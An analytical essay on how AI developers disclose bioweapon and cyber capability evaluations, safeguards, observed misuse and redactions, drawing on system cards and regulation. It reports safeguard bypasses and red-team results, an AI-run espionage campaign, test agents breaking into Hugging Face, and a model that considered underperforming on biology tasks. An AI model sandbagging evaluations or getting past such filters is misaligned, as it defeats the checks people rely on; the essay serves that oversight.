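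The ratchet is a concern for cyber too. Anthropic reports in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 is far ahead of one earlier Claude model on skills such as exploit development and only modestly ahead of another. Readers can learn about the pace of progress from these comparisons, but not how many attackers could now do something they couldn't do before.

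### A worked example: novices in a laboratory

Benchmarks leave out the human user. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, who had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

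The main outcome, which the researchers registered beforehand, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Hardly anyone in either group completed it, so the researchers later pooled data from all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
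| Core sequence, pooled model | | | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical single task, pooled model | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

A developer could truthfully summarise this as "no significant uplift". Many readers would take that to mean that AI doesn't help novices, which the trial doesn't show. In statistics, "not significant" means only that chance could easily explain the difference. If 6.6 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, the first interval is compatible with anything from under 2 percent to about 17 percent succeeding with AI.

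The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect when successes were so rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

With the intervals, a reader can see that a 1.4-fold gain is the best estimate for a typical task, that no gain is still plausible, and that a fivefold gain looks very unlikely for these users and models. The reader also needs to know that 1.4 applies to one task. Assuming the same gain at each of three steps and multiplying would give nearly 2.9, but the researchers' own model puts the gain for the whole core sequence at 1.32. Because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the fact, it deserves less weight than a registered result would.

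Some of the other findings suggest a modest benefit. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 procedural stages tracked, and 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

The phrase "no significant uplift" also omits when the trial took place and which models it tested. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, six months after the trial ended. By then Anthropic was assessing the risk from Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that cites the trial in support of a newer model has to argue that the newer model is no more helpful to novices. Readers can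 only challenge that argument if they know which models the participants used.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. More practised users might have got more help from the same models. But a real attacker would also have to acquire materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial's participants did not have to do.

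A developer could add the interval, the model names and the dates in about 50 words, so there is little excuse for leaving them out.

### A close call: Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic's card of 9 June 2026 covers one model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a few vetted partners can use it. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but finds that it doesn't cross the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

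The two statements are compatible because of how Anthropic defines its thresholds. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached it. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic believes, roughly, that Mythos 5 could make such a team much faster and more likely to succeed but could not replace those experts. Anthropic says this judgement is much less clear than it was for previous models.

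Anthropic publishes a good deal of evidence against its own conclusion. In the strongest example, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the pairs included a plant disease specialist. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic infers that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

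That may be true, but six pairs are very few. If all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every pair also had access to the model, so the only no-AI baseline is the graders' estimate.

The automated tests are better documented. In one, the model had to predict the properties of biological sequences and design new ones. Anthropic compares its results with those of 57 skilled people and plots each of the model's attempts except those below the human median. It also keeps the benchmarks from earlier cards, even though it has since found more informative measures. Mythos 5 beat the 90th percentile of the human participants on prediction. It did better on most measures in a variant with a much longer time limit, twice the token budget and reports of earlier attempts to read. The standard test may understate what a patient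 user could get from the model, although some of the improvement presumably came from the earlier reports. Anthropic describes strong results on this test as necessary but insufficient for the capability it is worried about.

The case that the model is below the threshold rests mostly on expert opinion. Reviewers found that the model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas they considered novel. It also tended to go along with flawed plans, including some whose flaws it had detected. In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. These weaknesses matter because a world-leading expert would be expected to have original ideas and notice when a plan won't work.

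Two of Anthropic's supporting arguments seem weaker. One is that the model's performance drops quickly when users lack scientific expertise or skill with language models. But CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, which could hire people with both. The other is that Anthropic couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, which is a good reason for uncertainty but doesn't favour either conclusion.

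Readers have to take several other things on trust. Anthropic doesn't say which combination of results would have put the model over the CB-2 threshold, so readers can't check whether the threshold changed. Its expert reviews and uplift trials mostly used an earlier version of the model without refusal training. Anthropic expects that version to be about as capable as the final one but didn't compare them directly, and it noticed that the earlier version sometimes considered refusing biology tasks or underperforming on them. In the chemistry trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet group without giving either group's scores. As with "no significant uplift", readers can't tell how large the difference was, and here the wording may overstate it.

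Anthropic says the remaining catastrophic risk from novel weapons is low but higher than for any previous model, and gives no numerical estimate. It promised a fuller analysis in a Risk Report. A later Risk Report has a section on chemical and biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the card for the successor model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model does not reach CB-2.

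For the June assessment, the consultancy Deloitte ran a panel of biological defence specialists, organisations including SecureBio and Dyno Therapeutics supplied tests, and independent experts graded some of the exercises. This outside involvement makes the individual results more credible. But Anthropic summarises the Deloitte panel's findings in its own words, and its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. The chemical and biological section includes no outside judgement on whether the evidence supports that determination.

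METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed what such a verdict could add when it reviewed a different risk. With access to non-public material, it examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion that the risk is very low. The conclusion could still be correct, but a reader with only the public text would have struggled to establish that the argument for it fell short. METR published both its original review and an updated one in which it anticipates Anthropic's revisions, so readers can see what changed in response to criticism.

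## How to report safeguards, forms of access and misuse already seen

A capability result describes what a model can do for someone with full access to it, but the misuse risk also depends on who has that access and what stops everyone else. In June 2026, Anthropic tested whether its newest model could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. With safeguards off, the model succeeded in 88.4 percent of 250 attempts. The version most customers use passes such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 8.8 percent. A report needs both figures to show what most customers can do with the product and what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed.

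In its draft, NIST asks developers to document the level of access in each deployment and the misuse risk they assessed for it.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Fable 5, the general version, and Mythos 5, the restricted version, have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine what a model can do. At launch, Anthropic lifted the cyber filters for the first Mythos 5 users, who were cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It also planned to lift the biology and chemistry filters, but not the cyber filters, for selected biology researchers. The risk from a stolen account would therefore depend on which filters Anthropic had lifted for its owner.

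Anthropic disclosed some of its safeguards by channel. It keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, whether customers reach them directly or through another company's platform, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It also compares the programming interface (API) with the claude.ai app in its cards. In the September card for the successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports harmless responses to 94.67 percent of harmful single requests through the API and 99.53 percent in the app, where standing instructions add safety rules. Harmful answers were therefore about 11 times as common through the API, a gap that a single average would have hidden. Anthropic graded strictly and left out some of the safeguards it uses in production, so customers would see different rates.

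Other parts are harder to follow. In the June card's cyber section, Anthropic says that flagged requests to Fable 5 go to the older model on "most interfaces" but doesn't name the exceptions. In September it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. The second phrase may refer only to the version it tested, but readers can't be sure what vetted customers get. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to every Claude Enterprise customer, so readers need to know what a malicious customer could get out of that separate channel.

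### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used one name for every level of access. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the model is the company's first to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that general users are limited to defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, and that OpenAI blocks the creation of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The same article reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building, so the score measures a skill that OpenAI is withholding from most customers.

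Before the launch, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first and that wider defensive access would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A report on such an arrangement should explain how the developer chooses these users, which limits still apply to them and how it would detect a stolen account. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse. Customers would need to know how often this happens to judge how serious the problem is.

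Developers can add new ways to access a model after release. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes in Astra's system card, and on 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that use the model. An agent that works unattended could help a malicious user in ways that a chat window can't, so the original assessment may not cover such agents. The dated list at least shows readers which material was added later.

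Because Anthropic uses two names, readers can more easily tell which version a result belongs to. If both versions shared one name, a statement such as "Astra refuses to write exploits" could be true for one customer and false for another.

### Models that people can download

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls on both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

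Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall the copies, add a filter to them or ban someone who runs the model on their own computer. Users can leave out any filter that works alongside the model, and they can train away its refusals. NIST counts both public release of the weights and modified versions offered by other companies as distribution channels. The original developer may never have tested those modified versions.

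A report on a downloadable model should therefore rely very little on refusals, filters and usage rules. It should focus on what the model can do after a skilled attacker has removed its safeguards and trained it further. NIST recommends finding the minimum access a red team (testers who play the attacker) needs to reach its goal. If the team fails through an API but succeeds with the weights, the developer needs a strong justification for publishing them.

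OpenAI ran a test of this kind on its downloadable gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold in both fields. The researchers also found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models. This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it will become outdated because attackers can keep the weights for years and apply training methods that nobody had in 2025.

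Some protection stays with the weights if the developer removed dangerous material from the training data. The developer should then report how much work testers needed to restore the knowledge. Hosting platforms can set terms and watch for misuse, as NIST suggests, but nobody can monitor private copies in the same way. The developer should say so, since readers might otherwise find a lack of known incidents reassuring.

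### What makes a safeguard claim checkable

For each red-team exercise, NIST wants a record of the goal, the team's expertise, resources, access and time, and how the team itself interpreted the outcome. The table adds further items and compares them with what Anthropic published about its cyber safeguards.

| Item | What readers need | What Anthropic published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack types | Whether testers tried single questions, long tasks and automated attacks | All of these, including an automated attacker with up to 400 turns |
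| Testers' effort | Hours, attempts, skills and access | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours in a public contest; 74 hours by one firm on Fable 5.1 |
| Miss rate | How many harmful attempts got through, and out of how many | The automated attacker completed 5% of short tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8 |
| False alarms | How many legitimate requests the safeguard blocked, and out of how many | Filters triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch; charts of blocked defensive work in September |
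| Coverage | Which harms, users and channels the safeguard covers | Lists of cyber uses that the filters should block or allow |
| Who tested | Names, independence and the testers' own conclusions | The UK AI Security Institute in its own words; other testers mostly in summary |

The figures for testing effort need to be read alongside the test conditions. At launch, Anthropic cited over 1,000 hours of contest testing in which no one found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. In the card, Anthropic adds that the public contestants attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. They also lacked API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't go back a step after being blocked. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

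The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the final safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers got answers to single offensive cyber questions. After about two more days, they sometimes got several steps of a malicious task but couldn't reliably get a complete one. The institute warns against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models. A few days of expert work seem to have been more informative than 100,000 attempts by contestants with limited tools. Anthropic published the institute's findings even though they fit poorly with its own description of breaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult".

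A miss rate depends on what the developer meant to block. Anthropic sorts cyber uses into four groups, from prohibited ones such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. Its cyber filters do not cover fraud and scams without malware. The boundaries also change. Everyone can use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, while Anthropic had set Fable 5 to block much of this work. A use that counted as a miss in June could be permitted in September, so the miss rate could fall without any improvement in the filter.

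Anthropic's September statement that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak does not rule out a high-severity one, because critical is the highest of five levels on its draft severity scale. The scale also measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond what available tools, including other models, already offer. As rival models improve, the same jailbreak can therefore drop to a lower level even though attackers can do just as much harm.

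The argument that a bypass adds little to existing tools can at least be tested. In June, after the Amazon report, Anthropic ran several other models, which it named, and all of them could reproduce the one exploit demonstration that the researchers had obtained. In September, the testing firm Trajectory Labs obtained working exploits in four sessions, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic says it expects less capable models to achieve comparable results unaided. That may be right, but a test like the one in June would have been more convincing.

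The launch figure for false alarms, under 5 percent of sessions, is the share of all sessions that triggered the filters. Some of the sessions that triggered them may have been malicious, and most of the rest probably had nothing to do with security or biology. If 2 percent of all sessions (an invented figure) were legitimate security work and the filters interrupted every one, the overall rate could still be under 5 percent, even though defenders could hardly use the model.

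### A hypothetical with two filters

Suppose a developer runs two filters on every request and blocks whatever either of them flags, and that the first misses 5 percent of harmful attempts and the second misses 20 percent. If the misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 percent of harmful attempts get through, or 100 out of 10,000. If the second filter misses everything the first one misses, 5 percent get through, or 500 out of 10,000. Readers can't tell how many attempts get past both filters if a report gives only the first filter's 95 percent success rate, so the developer needs to test the filters together.

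It is optimistic to assume that the two filters fail independently, because a developer may train both on similar examples and attackers will look for requests that pass both. Attackers can also keep trying. At a 1 percent miss rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer should therefore also report how quickly it suspends accounts that repeatedly trigger its filters.

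The number of harmful attempts that succeed also depends on how the filters are arranged. Anthropic runs its cyber filters in sequence. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic, and a second model examines only what the probe flags. This can reduce false alarms, but the second filter can't catch anything the probe missed. If both filters in the hypothetical worked in sequence and had to agree before blocking a request, 2,400 of 10,000 harmful attempts would get through if their misses were independent, and 2,000 if their misses fully overlapped. A reader who knows only the two separate miss rates therefore can't tell whether 100 or 2,400 attempts succeed. These numbers don't describe Anthropic's system, because Anthropic doesn't spell out how it combines the two verdicts.

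Anthropic does give a combined figure for one test, ExploitBench, where Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. However, the test measures exploit building, not attempts to disguise it. Readers would also want to know how far the model got before a run was flagged.

### Misuse that developers have already seen

Developers can also learn from misuse after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat-intelligence reports on malicious users they have caught. OpenAI began in February 2024 and published reports in February, June and October 2025. By October 2025, it had counted more than 40 networks it had disrupted. Anthropic published reports in April, August and November 2025. Google's threat intelligence group published accounts of Gemini misuse in January and November 2025. Readers can expect a report every few months, but not on a fixed date or for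 each new model.

The reports mostly consist of case studies. In each, the company describes who it thinks was responsible, what they tried to do with the model and how the company responded, usually by closing accounts and alerting others. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Google's January 2025 report found that state-backed groups mainly used Gemini to work faster and hadn't gained new capabilities. In November, Google described malware that queried a language model while running.

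Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign, published on 13 November 2025, is among the most detailed reports of misuse. In mid-September, the company detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

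This case involved a real attacker and real targets, unlike a benchmark. It also showed how the model's unreliability hindered the attacker. The 80 to 90 percent figure is harder to use because it could refer to time, steps or skill. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published technical traces of the attack, which other organisations could have used to check their own networks. Anthropic corrected its first description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The account doesn't establish the model's marginal risk, because a state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations with other tools.

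A system card could use such a case to report which safeguards failed, how long the misuse went on before anyone noticed and whether the new model's safeguards would have stopped it. The cyber sections of Anthropic's June and September 2026 cards give no count of misuse caught on earlier models. They do use some real traffic. In September, Anthropic sampled customers' sessions to measure how often its filters block defensive work.

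When OpenAI described its preparations for Astra, it reported checking its safeguards against a real incident. In July 2026, its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it used in production at the time would have prevented the break-in. No malicious user was involved, but developers could run the same check on known misuse and report the result in a model's card.

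### What developers tell the authorities

Threat-intelligence reports are voluntary and public. Incident reports go to authorities or other organisations, and most of the rules set deadlines.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Practice 7.3 | Misuse events in a category the developer defines | None | Incident databases, other developers |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
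| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach related to the model | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

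The EU deadlines apply to a first report and start when the developer learns its model was involved. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues state that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. They also want developers to set up tracking before an incident happens, because relevant information is often scattered and may be lost by the time anyone recognises the incident.

The espionage campaign would probably not have been reportable under California's present rules. Critical safety incidents there include harm from a catastrophic risk and injury resulting from stolen weights or loss of control. Anthropic reported no deaths and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, and people made the key decisions. The EU definition is broader, so data theft might count if it seriously harmed property or infringed fundamental rights. The public knows about the campaign because Anthropic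 chose to publish it. Official reporting would have revealed few details in either case, because the EU treats the reports as confidential and California publishes only an anonymised yearly summary.

Information could reach the public sooner under NIST's approach, because NIST recommends sharing verified reports with AI incident databases, some of which are public. But the developer decides which events to report and weighs the risks of disclosure. Governments may also learn of some misuse before the public does. In its June post, Anthropic promised to share its threat-intelligence reporting with US government partners before publication and to notify them promptly of significant jailbreaks.

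Developers could tell the public more by stating in each transparency report how many incidents they had reported to authorities and of what kind. For downloadable models, that number would be incomplete, because a developer that never learns its model was used in an attack can't report it, and the EU reporting deadline never starts.

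## What may be kept out of the public version

A developer can have good reasons to tell a regulator or an outside evaluator more than it tells the public. Publishing a detail might help an attacker, weaken a safeguard or give away a trade secret. These risks justify some omissions, though often narrower ones than they first seem to. The chance that readers might misread a detail is almost never a good reason to omit it.

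### What the rules allow

NIST's draft says developers should publish as much detail about their evaluation data and methods as they can without introducing risks to public safety, and as much about their safeguards as they can without making them ineffective. Practice 7.1 doesn't mention trade secrets, though the words "when possible" leave developers some room to keep their data sources private. In a footnote on sharing with other companies, NIST suggests weighing exposure against transparency when deciding who receives a document and how detailed it is. Developers can therefore still share details that are too dangerous to publish with selected recipients.

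The EU Code sets different rules for the regulator and the public. Under Measure 7.7, signatories give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may redact only what national security laws require. Those laws needn't be European, so a US company might have to hold back classified results, such as those from tests related to nuclear weapons. A signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory promptly sends an interim version that includes its justification for releasing the model.

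Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safety or security measures. The Code doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. Outside experts can find problems in a test from the public text alone, so it seems weak for a developer to argue that publication is never necessary because the AI Office already has everything.

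California lets a developer redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. According to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

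Of the three, only California's rule requires developers to tell the public that something is missing. But the rule covers only redactions, and large developers have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments. On a plain reading, leaving an awkward detail out of a summary is not a redaction, so the developer does not have to explain the omission.

| Reason for withholding | NIST draft | EU public summary | California |
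|---|---|---|---|
| It would help an attacker | Allowed | Not named, but only high-level descriptions are due | Allowed, as public safety or national security |
| It would weaken a safeguard | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, as cybersecurity or public safety |
| It is a trade secret | Not named in Practice 7.1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Readers would misread it | Not named | Not named | Not named |

### Details that would help an attacker

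This argument for withholding information assumes that an attacker lacks some piece of knowledge, that publication would supply it, and that the harm would outweigh the benefit to other readers. It works well for test items. For example, publishing a question about a failed step in growing a virus, along with the correct answer or a model's best answer, would give readers a small piece of laboratory instruction.

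The risk of helping attackers rarely justifies withholding an evaluation's score or most of its method. Some elicitation details are dangerous to publish, such as a prompt that reliably gets past refusals, but an attacker gains nothing from knowing how many questions the evaluation had or how much time the model was given.

Other readers can gain a lot from such details. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had a budget of one million tokens (the units of text a model processes) in one biology test, while human participants had two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an assessment based on public evidence, estimates from these figures that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the test may understate what the model can do. Outsiders couldn't have made this estimate if Anthropic hadn't published the token budget.

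A very specific result can be sensitive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states that expert testers found substantially increased risk in "certain parts" of the path to acquiring a biological weapon. It doesn't name the parts, which seems right, since naming them would tell an attacker where the model is most useful. Delaying publication wouldn't help much, because knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays dangerous, whereas a software company can fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

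### Details that would weaken a safeguard

To withhold details of a safeguard, the developer has to show that it works partly because attackers don't know those details, and that they wouldn't soon discover them by trying. That is plausible for the exact wording that triggers a filter, an unfixed jailbreak, or the criminal forums a company watches. It is much less plausible for a miss rate. An attacker who reads that 5 percent of attempts succeed may be encouraged to keep trying, but customers and regulators can't judge the safeguard without the number.

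Delaying publication works better for information about safeguards than for biological knowledge. The Next Web describes a gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons didn't run on the company's human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. If Anthropic had announced this in 2025, malicious people would have learned where to find an unfiltered model. By August 2026 the gap had closed, so disclosing it carried much less risk.

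Anthropic completely redacted another incident in the same report. The Next Web argues that the company could have described it in general terms. Even one sentence on the type of safeguard involved and whether the company had fixed the problem would have given readers some information, although outsiders can't judge whether publishing that sentence would have been safe.

### Trade secrets

The commercial argument for withholding information is that rivals would copy it, causing the developer a substantial loss that the public's gain would not make up for. Training techniques, model architecture and data sources can meet these conditions, but the number of people in a trial and their scores seem unlikely to. Developers can also often remove the confidential detail and publish the rest. For example, Anthropic reports that a major life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions from its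 biology filters, but does not name the company.

In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) withheld commercially sensitive text when publishing it would reveal secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". This is a better test than California's, which allows a redaction if it is necessary to protect a trade secret, regardless of what the public loses. Sharing the withheld text confidentially with readers such as the AI Office can avoid most of the commercial risk, because the damage comes from competitors seeing it.

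### Details that readers would misread

Public reports are sometimes misread. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the organisations using it. It disclosed that in certain computer-use tests the model had knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts toward chemical weapons and "other heinous crimes". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) included the qualification and explained that the assessment mostly concerned the model's own actions and that Anthropic considered the risk low but not negligible. A reader who saw only the headline would have missed this. The summary above NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* was blunter, stating that the AI "assisted in chemical weapon development".

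But to justify leaving the finding out, a developer would also have to show that readers would understand the risk better without it than with a clear explanation, which is rarely true. Anthropic could have said how often the behaviour occurred and what the help consisted of, in general terms. The phrase in the headline also came from Anthropic.

Developers are badly placed to decide which findings the public would misread, because the alarming findings are also the ones that hurt sales. If a risk of misreading justified withholding findings, it would justify withholding reassuring ones too, since "no significant uplift" is at least as easy to misread as "heinous crimes".

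### A redacted report and its outside readers

In the chemical and biological section of the February Risk Report, Anthropic marks cuts "for public safety considerations" in its accounts of how it vets users, pays people to find jailbreaks and watches criminal markets. It removed one subsection on safeguards entirely. One item in a list of recent changes is redacted without a stated reason. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the missing reason doesn't show a breach of California's rule, although the rule is meant to prevent this kind of gap.

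The remaining text is still informative. Besides the life sciences company and a government product, a few hundred users are exempt from the filters. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. It also says it has given less priority to offline monitoring, a safeguard it described in 2025, because it didn't find the results actionable enough. Anthropic published these details even though some could interest an attacker. The table of capability results has no marked redactions.

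Outside reviewers have seen the full text of some Anthropic reports. For its 2025 pilot report, the company gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts and asked it to comment on the redactions. METR (2025) also obtained other non-public evidence and found the redactions justified on balance. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* adds that METR interviewed an employee to verify many of the company's claims. In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as METR (2026) confirms.

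Those two reports concern a model's own behaviour. METR's review of the February Risk Report covered the section on automated research, so readers can't use it to judge whether the redactions about biological safeguards were reasonable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but didn't. He credits the report for its candour, but readers still have to presume that Anthropic hasn't left out the worst.

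The company's updated Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to disclose any redactions in public risk reports, according to a news item on Webull.

A reviewer's report may also have gaps. OpenAI reviewed METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in before publication, and METR removed some material, including longer extracts from the agents' reasoning. Lucas Sato of METR listed the kinds of material removed and said the redactions did not affect the conclusions or tone. Listing the cuts is good practice, and it would be even more reassuring if the developer had no say over them.

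### One result for three audiences

The February Risk Report includes a trial that shows how much each audience could see. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, and the other group had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans, and every participant made critical errors. The control group scored 25 percent and the Claude group 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic reports this as a 2.53-fold uplift, below the 2.8 threshold for its stricter protections, known as ASL-3.

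The public got all of those figures and can use them to check how the result compares with the threshold. If the control score is exactly 25 percent, a 2.8-fold uplift means a score of 70 percent, which is within the range of 50 to 76, so the result wasn't clearly below the threshold. (Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Opus 4 anyway.) The table leaves out the number of participants, the spread in the control group and the meaning of "plus or minus 13", all of which could be made public without helping an attacker.

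To check Deloitte's grading, an outside evaluator would need the rubric, the plans and the individual scores, under a confidentiality agreement. These have to stay private because they reveal the mistakes that would make several weapons plans fail, and someone could use that information to correct them. The evaluator could regrade a sample of the plans and publish whether it agreed with Deloitte, without describing the plans.

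The regulator's access would depend on the jurisdiction. If the developer had signed the EU Code and the trial was relevant to a model the Code covers, the AI Office would receive the results, random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the developer's argument from this evidence for releasing the model. It could ask for more detail on the evaluation and specify a secure channel for the Model Report. California's Office of Emergency Services would normally have only the public version, because the confidential summaries it receives cover only developers' internal use of their models.

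### The dispute over publishing more

Critics of the current rules mostly want someone to be able to check developers' claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press coverage, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and a vague transparency report gives all of them less information to use.

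Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that benchmarks are the only biological tests whose published results readers can clearly interpret, since they usually come with example questions. Developers disclose too little about other kinds of test. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about that model but asks for an assessor who can see all the non-public data and get answers to follow-up questions.

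At least one developer, Anthropic, accepts much of this in principle. Its Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that governments require frontier developers to use external evaluators and to disclose results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis.

Besides invoking secrecy, developers can argue that harsh penalties could make reports less honest, because a company that admits to a weak test or a failed safeguard gives prosecutors and legislators material that a vaguer rival does not. California's legislators made some allowance for this. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes that addressed opponents' concerns. One exempts good-faith statements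 that were reasonable in the circumstances from the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Another cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

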